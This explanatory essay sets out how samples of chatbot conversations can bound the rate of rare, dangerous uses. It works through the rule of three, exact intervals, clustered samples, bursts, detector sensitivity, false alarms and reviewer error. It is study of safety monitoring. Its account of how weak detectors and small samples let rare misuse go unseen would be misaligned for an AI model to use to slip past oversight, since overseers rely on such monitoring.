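# How far samples of language model usage can bound rare, high-consequence uses

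## What a usage sample is and what it is asked to prove

Usage sampling means classifying a sample of the conversations, messages or accounts on a language model service to learn how people use the model. AI companies do this regularly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes monthly figures on what its customers ask for, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has analysed its own traffic in batches of a million or more conversations. Most of the published results concern everyday uses, such as the share of traffic that is homework or computer code.

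The same method is much harder to apply to uses that almost never occur but could do enormous damage, such as getting help to build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. If a company looks through a million conversations and finds no such use, it has learned something about how rare these uses are, but much less than you might expect from a sample that large.

### The steps of a usage study

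In a usage study, researchers choose a unit, draw a sample, have a model or a person assign each sampled unit to a category, and report the share in each category. OpenAI's Signals programme is a large current example. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) describes its October 2026 release, which uses a million consumer ChatGPT messages for each month from July 2024 to September 2026. A language model reads each message in the context of the conversation so far and picks one of 23 labels, such as translation or computer programming. The published files merge these labels into seven topics. In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and technical help 4.6%.

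According to the method notes for the first version of Signals, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts in these files for privacy, pools rare work activities into an "other" bucket and rounds shares to three decimal places. The smallest nonzero share a table can show is therefore one in a thousand. The notes also list no label for harmful purposes, so a question about a nerve agent would presumably be classed as specific information or how-to advice, just as a question about bicycle repair would be.

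The choice of unit matters more for rare uses than for common ones. Signals counts messages, while OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts users, following a 0.1% sample of people who opened accounts between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. If 1,000 people each hold ten conversations in a week, with five messages per conversation, and one of them sends one dangerous request, the prevalence of dangerous use that week is one in 50,000 messages, one in 10,000 conversations or one in 1,000 users.

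Published summaries do not always distinguish messages from conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a model label messages, then reported that three topics made up nearly 80% of "all conversations". The difference hardly matters for topics that large, but it could change a bound on a rare use by a large factor.

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single conversation, however good the classifier. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's post about its analysis tool of the same name, reports that the company removed a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the rules, although no individual conversation did.

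Every sample also has limited coverage, meaning that it can be drawn from only a share of a model's traffic. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the plans that individuals generally manage for themselves, and omits enterprise traffic and the coding agent Codex. Its sample also omits people who have deleted their accounts or refused the use of their data for training, as Rijo notes, and includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18. The analysis of ChatGPT's adoption omits banned users. These exclusions are sensible in a study of how people write emails, but they make dangerous use harder to study, because someone who plans a crime has an obvious reason to delete the account afterwards, and the company has probably already found abuse on the accounts it banned.

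### Counting a known category and discovering new ones

Researchers use such samples for two tasks. One is to count cases of a category they have defined in advance. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often conversations with Claude might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions at odds with their own values. They defined each problem, with four grades from none to severe, and applied the definitions to 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger model graded the rest. They found severe "reality distortion potential", such as Claude confirming a user's delusion, in 0.076% of conversations.

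The team compared the larger model's grades with human grades and found that over 95% were within one step of the human grade. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-step scale. If the model grades a severe case as moderate, the grade still meets the standard, but the count of severe cases is one too low.

The other task is to discover categories that nobody has thought to define, which researchers do by clustering. A program turns a short description of each conversation into a list of numbers and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close together. A language model then writes a title for each group. Clio, which works this way, found thousands of small groups in a million conversations, including dream interpretation and crossword hints. Anthropic presents the approach as a complement to ordinary safety tests, which require someone to know beforehand what to look for.

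Bounding prevalence requires counting, which means labeling every item in the sample yes or no and having some idea of how often those labels are wrong. Clustering provides neither the labels nor their error rate for a use too rare to form a group, though it may well suggest which category to count next. Sharma and colleagues graded conversations to get the shares and clustered the worrying ones to see what they looked like.

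Their study also shows that what a sample can prove depends heavily on what the researchers set out to count. They screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they hold that a model should not empower such a user. So nobody can cite those 1.5 million conversations as a large sample in which no weapons work appeared, since the researchers weren't looking for it.

### Prevalence, bounds and the errors of a detector

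Suppose an inbox holds 1,000 emails, of which 20 are spam. *Prevalence* is the share of items that belong to a category, so the prevalence of spam is 2% of emails. A prevalence figure needs a unit, because the same spam might come from 10% of the senders.

Suppose a spam filter flags 18 of the 20 spam emails. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90%. (Many papers call this recall.) The filter also flags 49 of the 980 genuine emails. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is therefore 5%, and its specificity, which is one minus that rate, is 95%. The spam folder now holds 67 emails, of which 18 are spam. The filter's *precision*, the share of flagged items that are true cases, is therefore about 27%. Most of the flagged emails are genuine, even though the filter has good sensitivity and a low false positive rate, because there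 were far more genuine emails than spam.

Detectors for language model traffic sometimes flag harmless conversations and miss harmful ones. Anthropic found that its safety classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés, because a résumé contains personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat statistics. The same classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when the user asked Claude to translate it. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the smaller screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem (its sensitivity), so roughly one in ten of them never reached the larger model.

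An *upper bound* is the highest prevalence still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, which is 95% unless the text gives another figure. Suppose someone draws 100 emails at random from a huge archive and finds no spam. If 3% of the archive were spam, a draw of 100 would contain none about one time in twenty, so 3% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. (Statisticians call the shortcut for this, three divided by the number of items drawn, the rule of three.) The bound is not an estimate of the true share, which may be far lower, or zero. There is no way to tell which from this sample alone.

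### Why a rare use can matter

For any kind of use, the expected harm in a given period is a product:

expected harm = N × p × h

Here N is the number of uses of the model, p is the prevalence of the harmful kind, and h is the average harm per use of that kind. Most people who ask about a dangerous pathogen will never hurt anybody, so h is an average over many harmless outcomes and perhaps a few terrible ones. Sampling gives information only about p. The company knows N from its own records, and h has to come from another source, such as an expert assessment of what an attacker could do with the model's help.

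The product can be large even when p is very small. For example, a use that occurs once in a million conversations and does 10,000 units of harm each time does as much total harm as a nuisance that occurs in 1% of conversations and does one unit each time. Over 100 million conversations, each adds up to a million units.

Sharma and colleagues assumed 100 million conversations a day, a figure they call conservative, to convert their 0.076% into about 76,000 conversations a day. For convenience, the worked examples here use the same assumption. At that volume, a use with a prevalence of one in a million conversations occurs 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. A count of conversations does not show whether those 100 come from 100 people or from one.

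The assumption of 100 million conversations a day looks low for the largest service. By mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, people were sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Those messages would fit into 100 million conversations only if conversations averaged at least 25 messages each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Daily counts of rare cases based on 100 million conversations are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for such a service.

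### The claim under test

A usage sample might support the claim that a given kind of dangerous use occurs in less than some tolerable share of conversations. To establish this, a researcher has to show that the upper bound on prevalence is below that share.

The tolerable rate comes from outside the sample. Someone has to decide how much expected harm is acceptable. Dividing that amount by the harm per use gives the acceptable number of uses, and dividing that number by the traffic gives the tolerable rate. At 100 million conversations a day, a limit of one case a day means a tolerable rate of one in 100 million conversations, and a limit of one case a year means one in 36.5 billion. If traffic doubles while the acceptable harm stays the same, the tolerable rate halves, so a bound that was low enough last year may no longer be.

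This claim would be useful to someone arguing that a general-purpose model is safe. An engineer can test a model that only reads X-rays by giving it X-rays, but nobody can list everything people will do with a model that takes any request. Anthropic cites the scale and diversity of possible uses as a reason safety monitoring is so difficult. Tests before release can show that a model can give dangerous help, or that it stops refusing under pressure, but they can't show how often people will try to get that help. A developer whose model did badly on such tests could still defend its release if usage data showed that attempts were rare enough. The evidence would also be fairly easy to gather, since the developer already handles the conversations.

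The argument works only if "dangerous use" means the same thing throughout. We can count requests in a sample, or only those the model fulfilled, but the harm mostly happens later and elsewhere, where no transcript records it. Sharma and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when they searched for signs that users had actually made value judgments at odds with their own values. They found no instance, but did not conclude that it never happens. They note that, for the harms they studied, people who come to regret a decision may never return to the chat to mention it.

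Four problems make it hard to support the claim with a usage sample. First, the sample may be too small. A use that occurs once in a million conversations will quite often be absent from a sample of a million by chance. Second, detectors make errors. When true cases are very rare, even a tiny false positive rate produces far more false alarms than true detections, and detectors with imperfect sensitivity also miss some true cases. Third, small categories tend to be missing from the results, either because the sample contains no member of them or because the company drops or merges them to protect privacy. Fourth, people who intend serious harm have good reason to conceal it, so the conversations that matter most may look the most ordinary.

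## How many conversations must be examined if every case is recognised

Suppose a company has a perfect detector, which flags every dangerous conversation it checks and no harmless ones. Real detectors make both kinds of error, but this case is the easiest to work out because the only uncertainty comes from random sampling. The company draws one million conversations at random from a day's traffic of 100 million, and the detector flags none of them. There could still be as many as three dangerous conversations per million, or 300 a day.

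### The rule of three

To get this figure, consider how likely a clean sample would be at each possible prevalence. If a share p of conversations is dangerous, a randomly drawn conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

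(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3. A clean sample of n conversations therefore gives a bound of about 3/n, and a bound of p requires a clean sample of about 3/p conversations.

The three in the rule of three is np, the average number of cases in such a sample. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 observations, the rule gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 14% (Eypasch, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

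The rule's name comes from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, a surgeon, later applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any of the series lost a limb or died because of a major blood vessel injury. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

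The bound is older than the 1983 article that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) credits with first stating the rule. Peto and Maidment derived it in *Tables of the upper limit to the estimate of the density* (1969) for microbiologists who test air or culture fluid for contamination. If 100 cubic feet of air from a sterilisation plant contain no contaminating particles, the upper bound is three particles per 100 cubic feet. They also applied it to aircraft, for which 1,000 flights without an accident give a bound of three accidents per 1,000 flights. A larger sample lowers the bound but cannot bring it to zero.

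The usual margin of error does not work when a sample contains no cases of the use. It is 1.96 times the standard error, which is estimated from the observed share. If that share is zero, the margin of error is also zero, which would wrongly imply that the company had proved the use never happens.

The best guess should be above zero even when the sample contains no cases. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) for a sample of size n, a formula that approximately minimises the largest expected error. For the sample of one million, this gives 0.4 per million conversations, or 40 a day. They also warn against multiplying several worst-case figures together, because the result is more pessimistic than any of the stated confidence levels implies. For the same reason, multiplying the upper bound on prevalence by the upper bound on harm per use does not give a 95% bound on expected harm.

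The 95% confidence level is a convention. The numerator is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so the upper bound from the sample of one million would be 230 or 460 dangerous conversations a day. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that uses the 90% level when estimating how many text records meet a criterion. The system reads at most 1,000 sampled records and returns an interval even when none of them matches.

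A company that takes many samples has reason to choose a stricter confidence level. If there are 300 dangerous conversations a day and the company samples a million conversations a day, it will get a clean sample on about 18 days a year. Anyone who sees only those 18 samples will underestimate the number of dangerous conversations. Pooling all the samples is better, and also gives a tighter bound if they are all clean.

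Researchers can easily mistake a sample with no cases for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how AI models behave when tools fail, included tests with failure rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000. It had 30 test cells at each of these rates, with 50 trials per cell, and none of the 90 cells contained a real failure. This was due to the small number of trials, not the models. The 4,500 trials would contain 2.4 failures on average, so there was about a 9% chance of seeing none.

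How much a sample with no harmful cases should change someone's mind depends partly on what they believed beforehand, and it can be very little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 520 prompts without harm favour a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only about 1.3.

### When the sample contains a few cases

Now suppose the detector flags one conversation in the million. The estimate is one per million, but the upper bound must be higher, and the rule of three no longer applies. The standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calls it by far the most widely used exact interval. "Exact" means that the method uses the actual probability of each count rather than a bell-curve approximation. Exact intervals are somewhat wider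 than approximate ones, so they need a larger sample to reach the same width.

For k cases in n conversations, the upper bound is the prevalence at which a sample would contain k cases or fewer only 5% of the time. With k = 0 this gives the equation above. For larger k there is no simple solution, but when cases are rare the bound is again a fixed number divided by n. The Particle Data Group (2026), which compiles reference material for physicists, lists these numbers as 3.00 for no cases, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. In the worked example, the bound rises from 300 dangerous conversations a day with no cases to 474 with one, 630 with two and 775 with three.

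A single confirmed case also gives a lower limit of 0.051 expected cases in the sample, so the company could be 95% confident that there are at least five dangerous conversations a day. One case in a sample of a million therefore leaves a range of about 5 to 474 a day, with a 5% risk of error at each end. With more cases, the range narrows relative to the number observed. For ten cases, the upper limit is 16.96, or 1.7 times the observed count.

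These are one-sided bounds. Many statistical packages report a two-sided 95% interval instead, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. When a sample contains no cases, the upper end of that interval is about 3.7/n, so two analysts can correctly get different bounds from the same data.

A sample of three million conversations can show that prevalence is below one per million only if it contains no cases. If the true prevalence is one in two million, a sample of that size has a 22% chance of containing no cases. If the true prevalence is one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A company that wants to allow for one case and still reach the same bound has to read 4.74 million conversations.

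Estimating the rate of a rare use takes even more data than bounding it. In simulations, *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) found that estimating a true rate of one in a million to within half its value takes about 17.5 million observations with the Clopper-Pearson method. This is almost six times the sample needed to bound the rate at one in a million when no cases are found.

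A company will often want to bound several dangerous uses at once, say twenty. If none of them appears in the sample, it can treat "any of the twenty" as one category, and the bound of three per million applies to their combined prevalence. If it wants twenty separate bounds whatever the sample contains, each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can exceed 5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses this problem for medical complications and engineering failures. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the twenty bounds, which raises the numerator for an unseen use from 3 to 6.

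### A fixed body of traffic

So far the bound has been for a rate, as though the traffic never ran out. A company may instead want to know how many dangerous conversations there were on one particular day. Say there were D of them, and the company read a fraction f of that day's traffic. Each dangerous conversation had a 1 − f chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escaped was about

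(1 − f)^D

In the worked example, f is 1%. The chance of missing every dangerous conversation is just over 5% if there are 298 of them and just under 5% if there are 299. A 1% sample that contains none therefore rules out only totals of 299 or more, which matches the figure in Peto and Maidment's table for this case. The answer is almost the same as before because a 1% sample removes very little of the traffic.

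The formula depends on the fraction of conversations read, not on the total number. A 1% sample in which no cases are found rules out 299 cases, whether the service handled a million conversations or a billion. The same relationship applies when veterinary inspectors test herds. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* (2026), guidance from the US animal health agency, gives an example with a test that detects 86% of infections. To detect an outbreak of ten infected animals, inspectors have to test about 30% of the herd, whether it has 200 animals or 1,000. But to detect an infection that affects 10% of the herd, they need to test 33 animals, whether the herd has 1,000 or 100,000.

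A large service can bound the percentage of its conversations that are dangerous by examining a small share of traffic, but showing that there are at most a few such conversations requires examining much more. With a perfect detector, ruling out 100 or more dangerous conversations in a day with 95% confidence requires examining about 3% of that day's traffic. Ruling out ten or more requires 26%, and ruling out two or more requires 78%. Ruling out even one requires 95%, because a smaller sample would miss a single dangerous conversation more than 5% of the time.

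By the same reasoning, if the company reads 95% of a year's traffic and finds nothing, it can be 95% confident that nobody used the model dangerously that year. But this does not show that the underlying rate is below one case a year. If cases occur at random times and average one a year, about 37% of years contain none, so even reading every conversation from a year without cases would not rule out that rate.

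Ruling out a rate of more than one case a year takes three years of examining every conversation and finding no cases. At 36.5 billion conversations a year, this is about 110 billion conversations. A count of past cases shows whether someone has already obtained dangerous help, but an argument for keeping a model in service depends on the future rate.

### Many conversations from one account

The rule of three assumes independent draws. If a company draws individual conversations at random from all its traffic, the sample is equally likely to miss all 300 dangerous conversations whether they come from one account or from different accounts.

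The problem arises when researchers draw accounts and then read several conversations from each. Suppose they draw 100,000 accounts and read ten conversations per account, for a total of one million. Someone who asks for help with a weapon once may well ask again, so the ten conversations carry less information than ten from different people. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. National Center for Health Statistics' *Reliability of Estimates* defines it as the variance of an estimate under the actual design, divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. For equal groups, the usual formula is

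design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per account, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how much more alike two conversations from the same account are than two from different accounts. The correlation is zero if conversations from the same account are no more alike, and one if each account's conversations are either all dangerous or all harmless. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect.

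Suppose each dangerous account has four dangerous conversations out of ten. Then ρ is one third, and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4. The million conversations provide only as much information as 250,000 independent ones, so the bound rises from three to 12 per million, or from 300 a day to 1,200. The same bound follows without the formula, because the sample bounds the share of dangerous accounts at 3 in 100,000, and four dangerous conversations out of ten in each of those accounts gives 12 per million.

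In the worst case, all ten conversations on a dangerous account are dangerous. The design effect is then ten, which raises the bound to 3,000 a day. If each dangerous account has only one dangerous conversation, the bound stays at about 300 a day.

A clean sample gives no information about which of these situations applies. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that when a sample contains no cases, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. Their standards then use the actual sample size and require a statistician to review the result. This is a reasonable rule for publishing health surveys, but a safety argument that used it would assume that dangerous conversations are spread evenly over accounts.

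*Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Korn and Graubard, 1998) gives a modified Clopper-Pearson interval for samples that contain cases, using the effective sample size in place of the actual one. If a sample contains no cases, researchers have to estimate ρ from other data, perhaps on a milder form of misuse that is common enough to count. A more cautious option is to treat the number of accounts as the sample size.

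### Bursts and new models

Dangerous use may also be concentrated in time. Suppose an automated account sends 3,000 dangerous requests in one day, each in its own conversation, and these are the only ones that month. If the company samples a million conversations from a single randomly chosen day, it has one chance in 30 of picking the right day. A sample from that day would contain about 30 cases, so the company would almost certainly find the misuse. If it picked any other day, it would find nothing, even if it read all 100 million of that day's conversations.

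If the company spreads the same million draws over the whole month, the sample contains one of the 3,000 conversations on average, and the chance of finding at least one rises from about 3% to 63%. A sample from one day or one week can give a valid bound only for that day or week. This limit also applies to the one-week sample that Sharma and colleagues used.

A longer sampling period helps against bursts, but the model may change before the period ends. Peto and Maidment stated their bound for the sterilisation plant assuming that its operating conditions stayed constant. A new language model changes the conditions, because it may be able to help with tasks its predecessor could not, or refuse fewer requests. News of what it can do may also attract new users. A clean sample from the old model gives no bound for the new one unless there is separate reason to think that dangerous use has not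 become more common.

Pooling conversations from different models can hide how weak the bound is for one of them. Suppose a company examines nine million conversations from an old model and one million from its replacement, and finds no cases. The pooled bound is 0.3 per million, but it applies only to that mixture. For the new model alone, the bound is three per million.

This also makes the bound of one case a year practically unattainable. If a developer replaces its main model every four months, each model handles about 12 billion conversations. If the developer reads every one of them and finds no dangerous use, the upper bound on the rate is one in four billion, which still allows about nine cases a year. To get a tighter bound, the developer has to assume that what it learned about one model carries over to the next.

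Samples can be more useful for detecting large changes in a known rate. In another of Peto and Maidment's examples, an air plant used to let through an average of five particles per 100 cubic feet, and after an improvement a 100-cubic-foot sample contains none. If the rate had not changed, a sample would contain no particles only 0.7% of the time. Smaller changes at low prevalence are much harder to detect. If a dangerous use goes from one to three per million conversations after a release, a sample of a million will contain three cases on average, but the old rate would also produce three or more cases about 8% of the time.

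### Users instead of conversations

A low bound per conversation can allow a much higher bound per user. Suppose 70 million people each hold ten conversations a week, or 700 million in total. If a sample of one million conversations drawn from the whole week contains no dangerous ones, the usual upper bound is three per million, or 2,100 dangerous conversations that week. If 2,100 different people held them, that would be 30 per million users. If each person involved held ten, that would be 210 people, or three per million users.

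The gap grows with the period. If the same million draws are spread over a year, the bound is still three per million conversations, but the service handles 36.5 billion conversations in that time, so up to 109,500 could be dangerous. If there were that many and each came from a different person, about one user in 640 would have made a dangerous request. Both figures are correct, although the rate per conversation sounds more reassuring.

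The company could instead sample 100,000 users and read all ten conversations each of them held in one week. If it finds nothing, the bound is 3 in 100,000 users, or 30 per million, the same as before. The bound on conversations is worse, because each user who misuses the model might have held up to ten dangerous conversations. If the detector recognises every case from a single conversation, sampling conversations at random bounds both users and conversations at least as well as sampling users. Reading whole accounts still helps to find misuse that no single conversation reveals.

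A compromise that requires less reading would be to draw 100,000 users and read one conversation from each, but this makes the bound on users much weaker. If one in ten of a user's conversations is dangerous, reading a single conversation would miss that user nine times out of ten, so the bound rises to 300 per million users. Similarly, APHIS notes that the chance of recognising an infected farm depends both on the test and on how many of the farm's animals the inspectors examine.

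Counting the different people who try is probably more useful than counting conversations if one person can do enormous damage after a single successful conversation. Conversations are the natural unit when each dangerous answer does about the same amount of harm.

### Sample sizes

The following table assumes a perfect detector, independent random draws and 100 million conversations a day. The last column shows how long the service takes to handle as many conversations as the clean sample contains.

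| Prevalence to rule out (conversations) | Cases at this prevalence | Clean sample required | Sample required if it contains one case | Equivalent in total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 a day | 3,000 | 4,700 | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 a day | 30,000 | 47,000 | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 a day | 300,000 | 470,000 | 4.3 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 a day | 3 million | 4.7 million | 43 minutes |
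| 1 in 10 million | 10 a day | 30 million | 47 million | 7.2 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 a day | 300 million | 470 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 37 a year | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 30 days |
| 1 in 36.5 billion | 1 a year | 110 billion | 173 billion | 3 years |

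## Missed cases and false alarms

The sample sizes so far assume a perfect detector. An imperfect one misses cases, which weakens the bound, and raises false alarms, which can outnumber real cases by a thousand to one. If a detector catches only 30% of dangerous conversations and finds none in a sample of a million, the true rate could still be as high as ten per million, compared with three for a perfect detector.

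### From the flag rate to prevalence

A share p of conversations is dangerous, and the detector flags these with probability Se, its sensitivity. The rest are harmless, and it flags these with probability 1 − Sp, its false positive rate, where Sp is the specificity. The share of all conversations that it flags, called the apparent rate q, is therefore:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Anyone who knows q, Se and Sp can solve this for p:

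p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It also works for the spam filter described earlier, which flagged 67 of 1,000 emails with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The correction gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 2%, which is the true share of spam and less than a third of the 6.7% that the filter flagged.

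In practice, the error rates come from a validation study that tests the detector on a limited number of items with known answers. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example with rapid HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. An earlier validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, so the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

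The correction can give a negative prevalence if the detector flags a smaller share of items than its supposed false positive rate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that this happens often. They also object that the usual correction treats the error rates as known exactly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar, and the model wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%. The study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate was below 3.2%, as can happen with a rare category.

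Several recent studies apply the correction to language models that act as judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people label a calibration set and researchers use it to estimate the judge's error rates. The corrected estimate can be very uncertain. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) measured how often language models give authoritarian answers, and resampled both the answers and the validation data to see how much the results varied. On one set of open questions, they estimated a rate of 52% for EuroLLM 9B, with a 95% interval from 33% to 100%.

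The correction is least reliable when the detector flags dangerous and harmless items at nearly the same rate. The correction's denominator is then close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses the correction cautiously. Its judge flags too many items, but it still reports the uncorrected violation rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a secondary analysis.

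### A thousand false alarms for each real case

Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of dangerous conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. At 100 million conversations a day, it will flag on average 90 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor AI agents, gives the formula for precision at a chosen prevalence:

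precision = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

Here the precision is 0.09%, or one real case in about 1,100 flags. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. This is why *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, also calculates precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%, the lowest of which is 10,000 times one in a million.

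People who collect web text in rare languages have the same problem. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes a classifier that would find 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in such a language. With a false positive rate of 0.01% across 100 billion documents, it would also pick out 10 million documents in other languages.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can't realistically recover the one true case from about 1,001 flags. Suppose the company tests the detector on 100,000 harmless conversations and it flags 100 of them. The standard error of the false positive rate is then about 100 flags per million, more than 100 times the 0.9 true flags the company wants to measure.

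Even if the company knew the false positive rate exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32 in a sample of a million conversations. The company would need about 3.3 billion conversations, or 33 days of all its traffic, for the number of true flags to exceed the usual 95% margin for this variation.

Veterinary inspectors sometimes use a cut-off instead. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock in which inspectors conclude that prevalence is below a chosen limit if no more than a certain number of animals test positive. For a use that occurs once in a million conversations, the cut-off would have to distinguish 1,000 flags from 1,001.

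### Reviewing the flags

Having people read the flagged conversations is much more effective. At one minute each, 1,000 flags take about 17 hours. If the reviewers recognise every false alarm, the final count contains no false positives, so the specificity of the whole process is 100%. Programmes to show that a country is free of a cattle disease usually make the same assumption. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that inspectors follow up every positive test until they confirm or dismiss it.

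Each randomly drawn conversation then produces a confirmed case with probability Se × p. If n conversations produce none, the rule of three bounds that product at 3/n, so the bound on prevalence is about:

p = 3 / (n × Se)

The table shows how sensitivity affects the bound if reviewers confirm no cases.

| Sensitivity | Upper bound from a million conversations | Cases a day at this bound | Sample needed to rule out one in a million |
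|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million | 300 | 3 million |
| 90% | 3.3 per million | 333 | 3.3 million |
| 50% | 6 per million | 600 | 6 million |
| 30% | 10 per million | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 10% | 30 per million | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 1% | 300 per million | 30,000 | 300 million |

If the sensitivity could be zero, there is no bound at all, because a detector that never flags anything would give the same result.

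*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate meant to catch failures flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The upper bound on the gate's sensitivity is therefore 13%, and the true figure could be zero. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help, because with no flags it gives a prevalence of zero or less, however many defects there are.

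The gate failed because nobody had connected it to the notes or scores of the AI judge behind it. It responded only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed checks, even though the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. A company therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole chain, from the first automatic screen to the final human decision.

Human reviewers also miss cases. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations for defects. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, the defect was real and one reviewer had missed it. If a detector flags 90% of true cases and reviewers confirm only 80% of those, the combined sensitivity is 72%, and the bound from a million conversations rises from 3.3 to 4.2 per million.

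### Cases that reviewers never see

Reviewing flagged conversations removes false alarms but can't recover missed cases, because reviewers never see the conversations the detector misses. It also measures only the detector's precision, and a detector with excellent precision can still have poor sensitivity.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) used a language model to identify job adverts that offered remote work. Almost every advert the model labelled remote was remote, so a researcher who read only those would have found few errors. But in some groups of jobs, up to 26% of the adverts without the label were also remote.

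Sensitivity also looks too high if researchers estimate it mainly from cases the detector found. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors checked only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the five cancers they found suggest about 50 in that group. After allowing for this, and for the 25 abnormal scans without a biopsy, the sensitivity is only 57%.

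This correction depends heavily on a few missed cases. The corrected sensitivity would be 87% if the 40 biopsies had found one cancer and 100% if they had found none. In a real study of a test for human papillomavirus, the reported sensitivity was 100% because doctors found no missed cases among the patients they checked. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

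An AI company could measure missed cases directly by having people read a random sample of the conversations that the detector did not flag. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how to combine separate samples of flagged and unflagged items into a lower bound on sensitivity. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-screening system that routinely uses such audits. The system weights each audited item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so if staff check one in 100 of the items that passed automatically, each missed case they find counts as 100.

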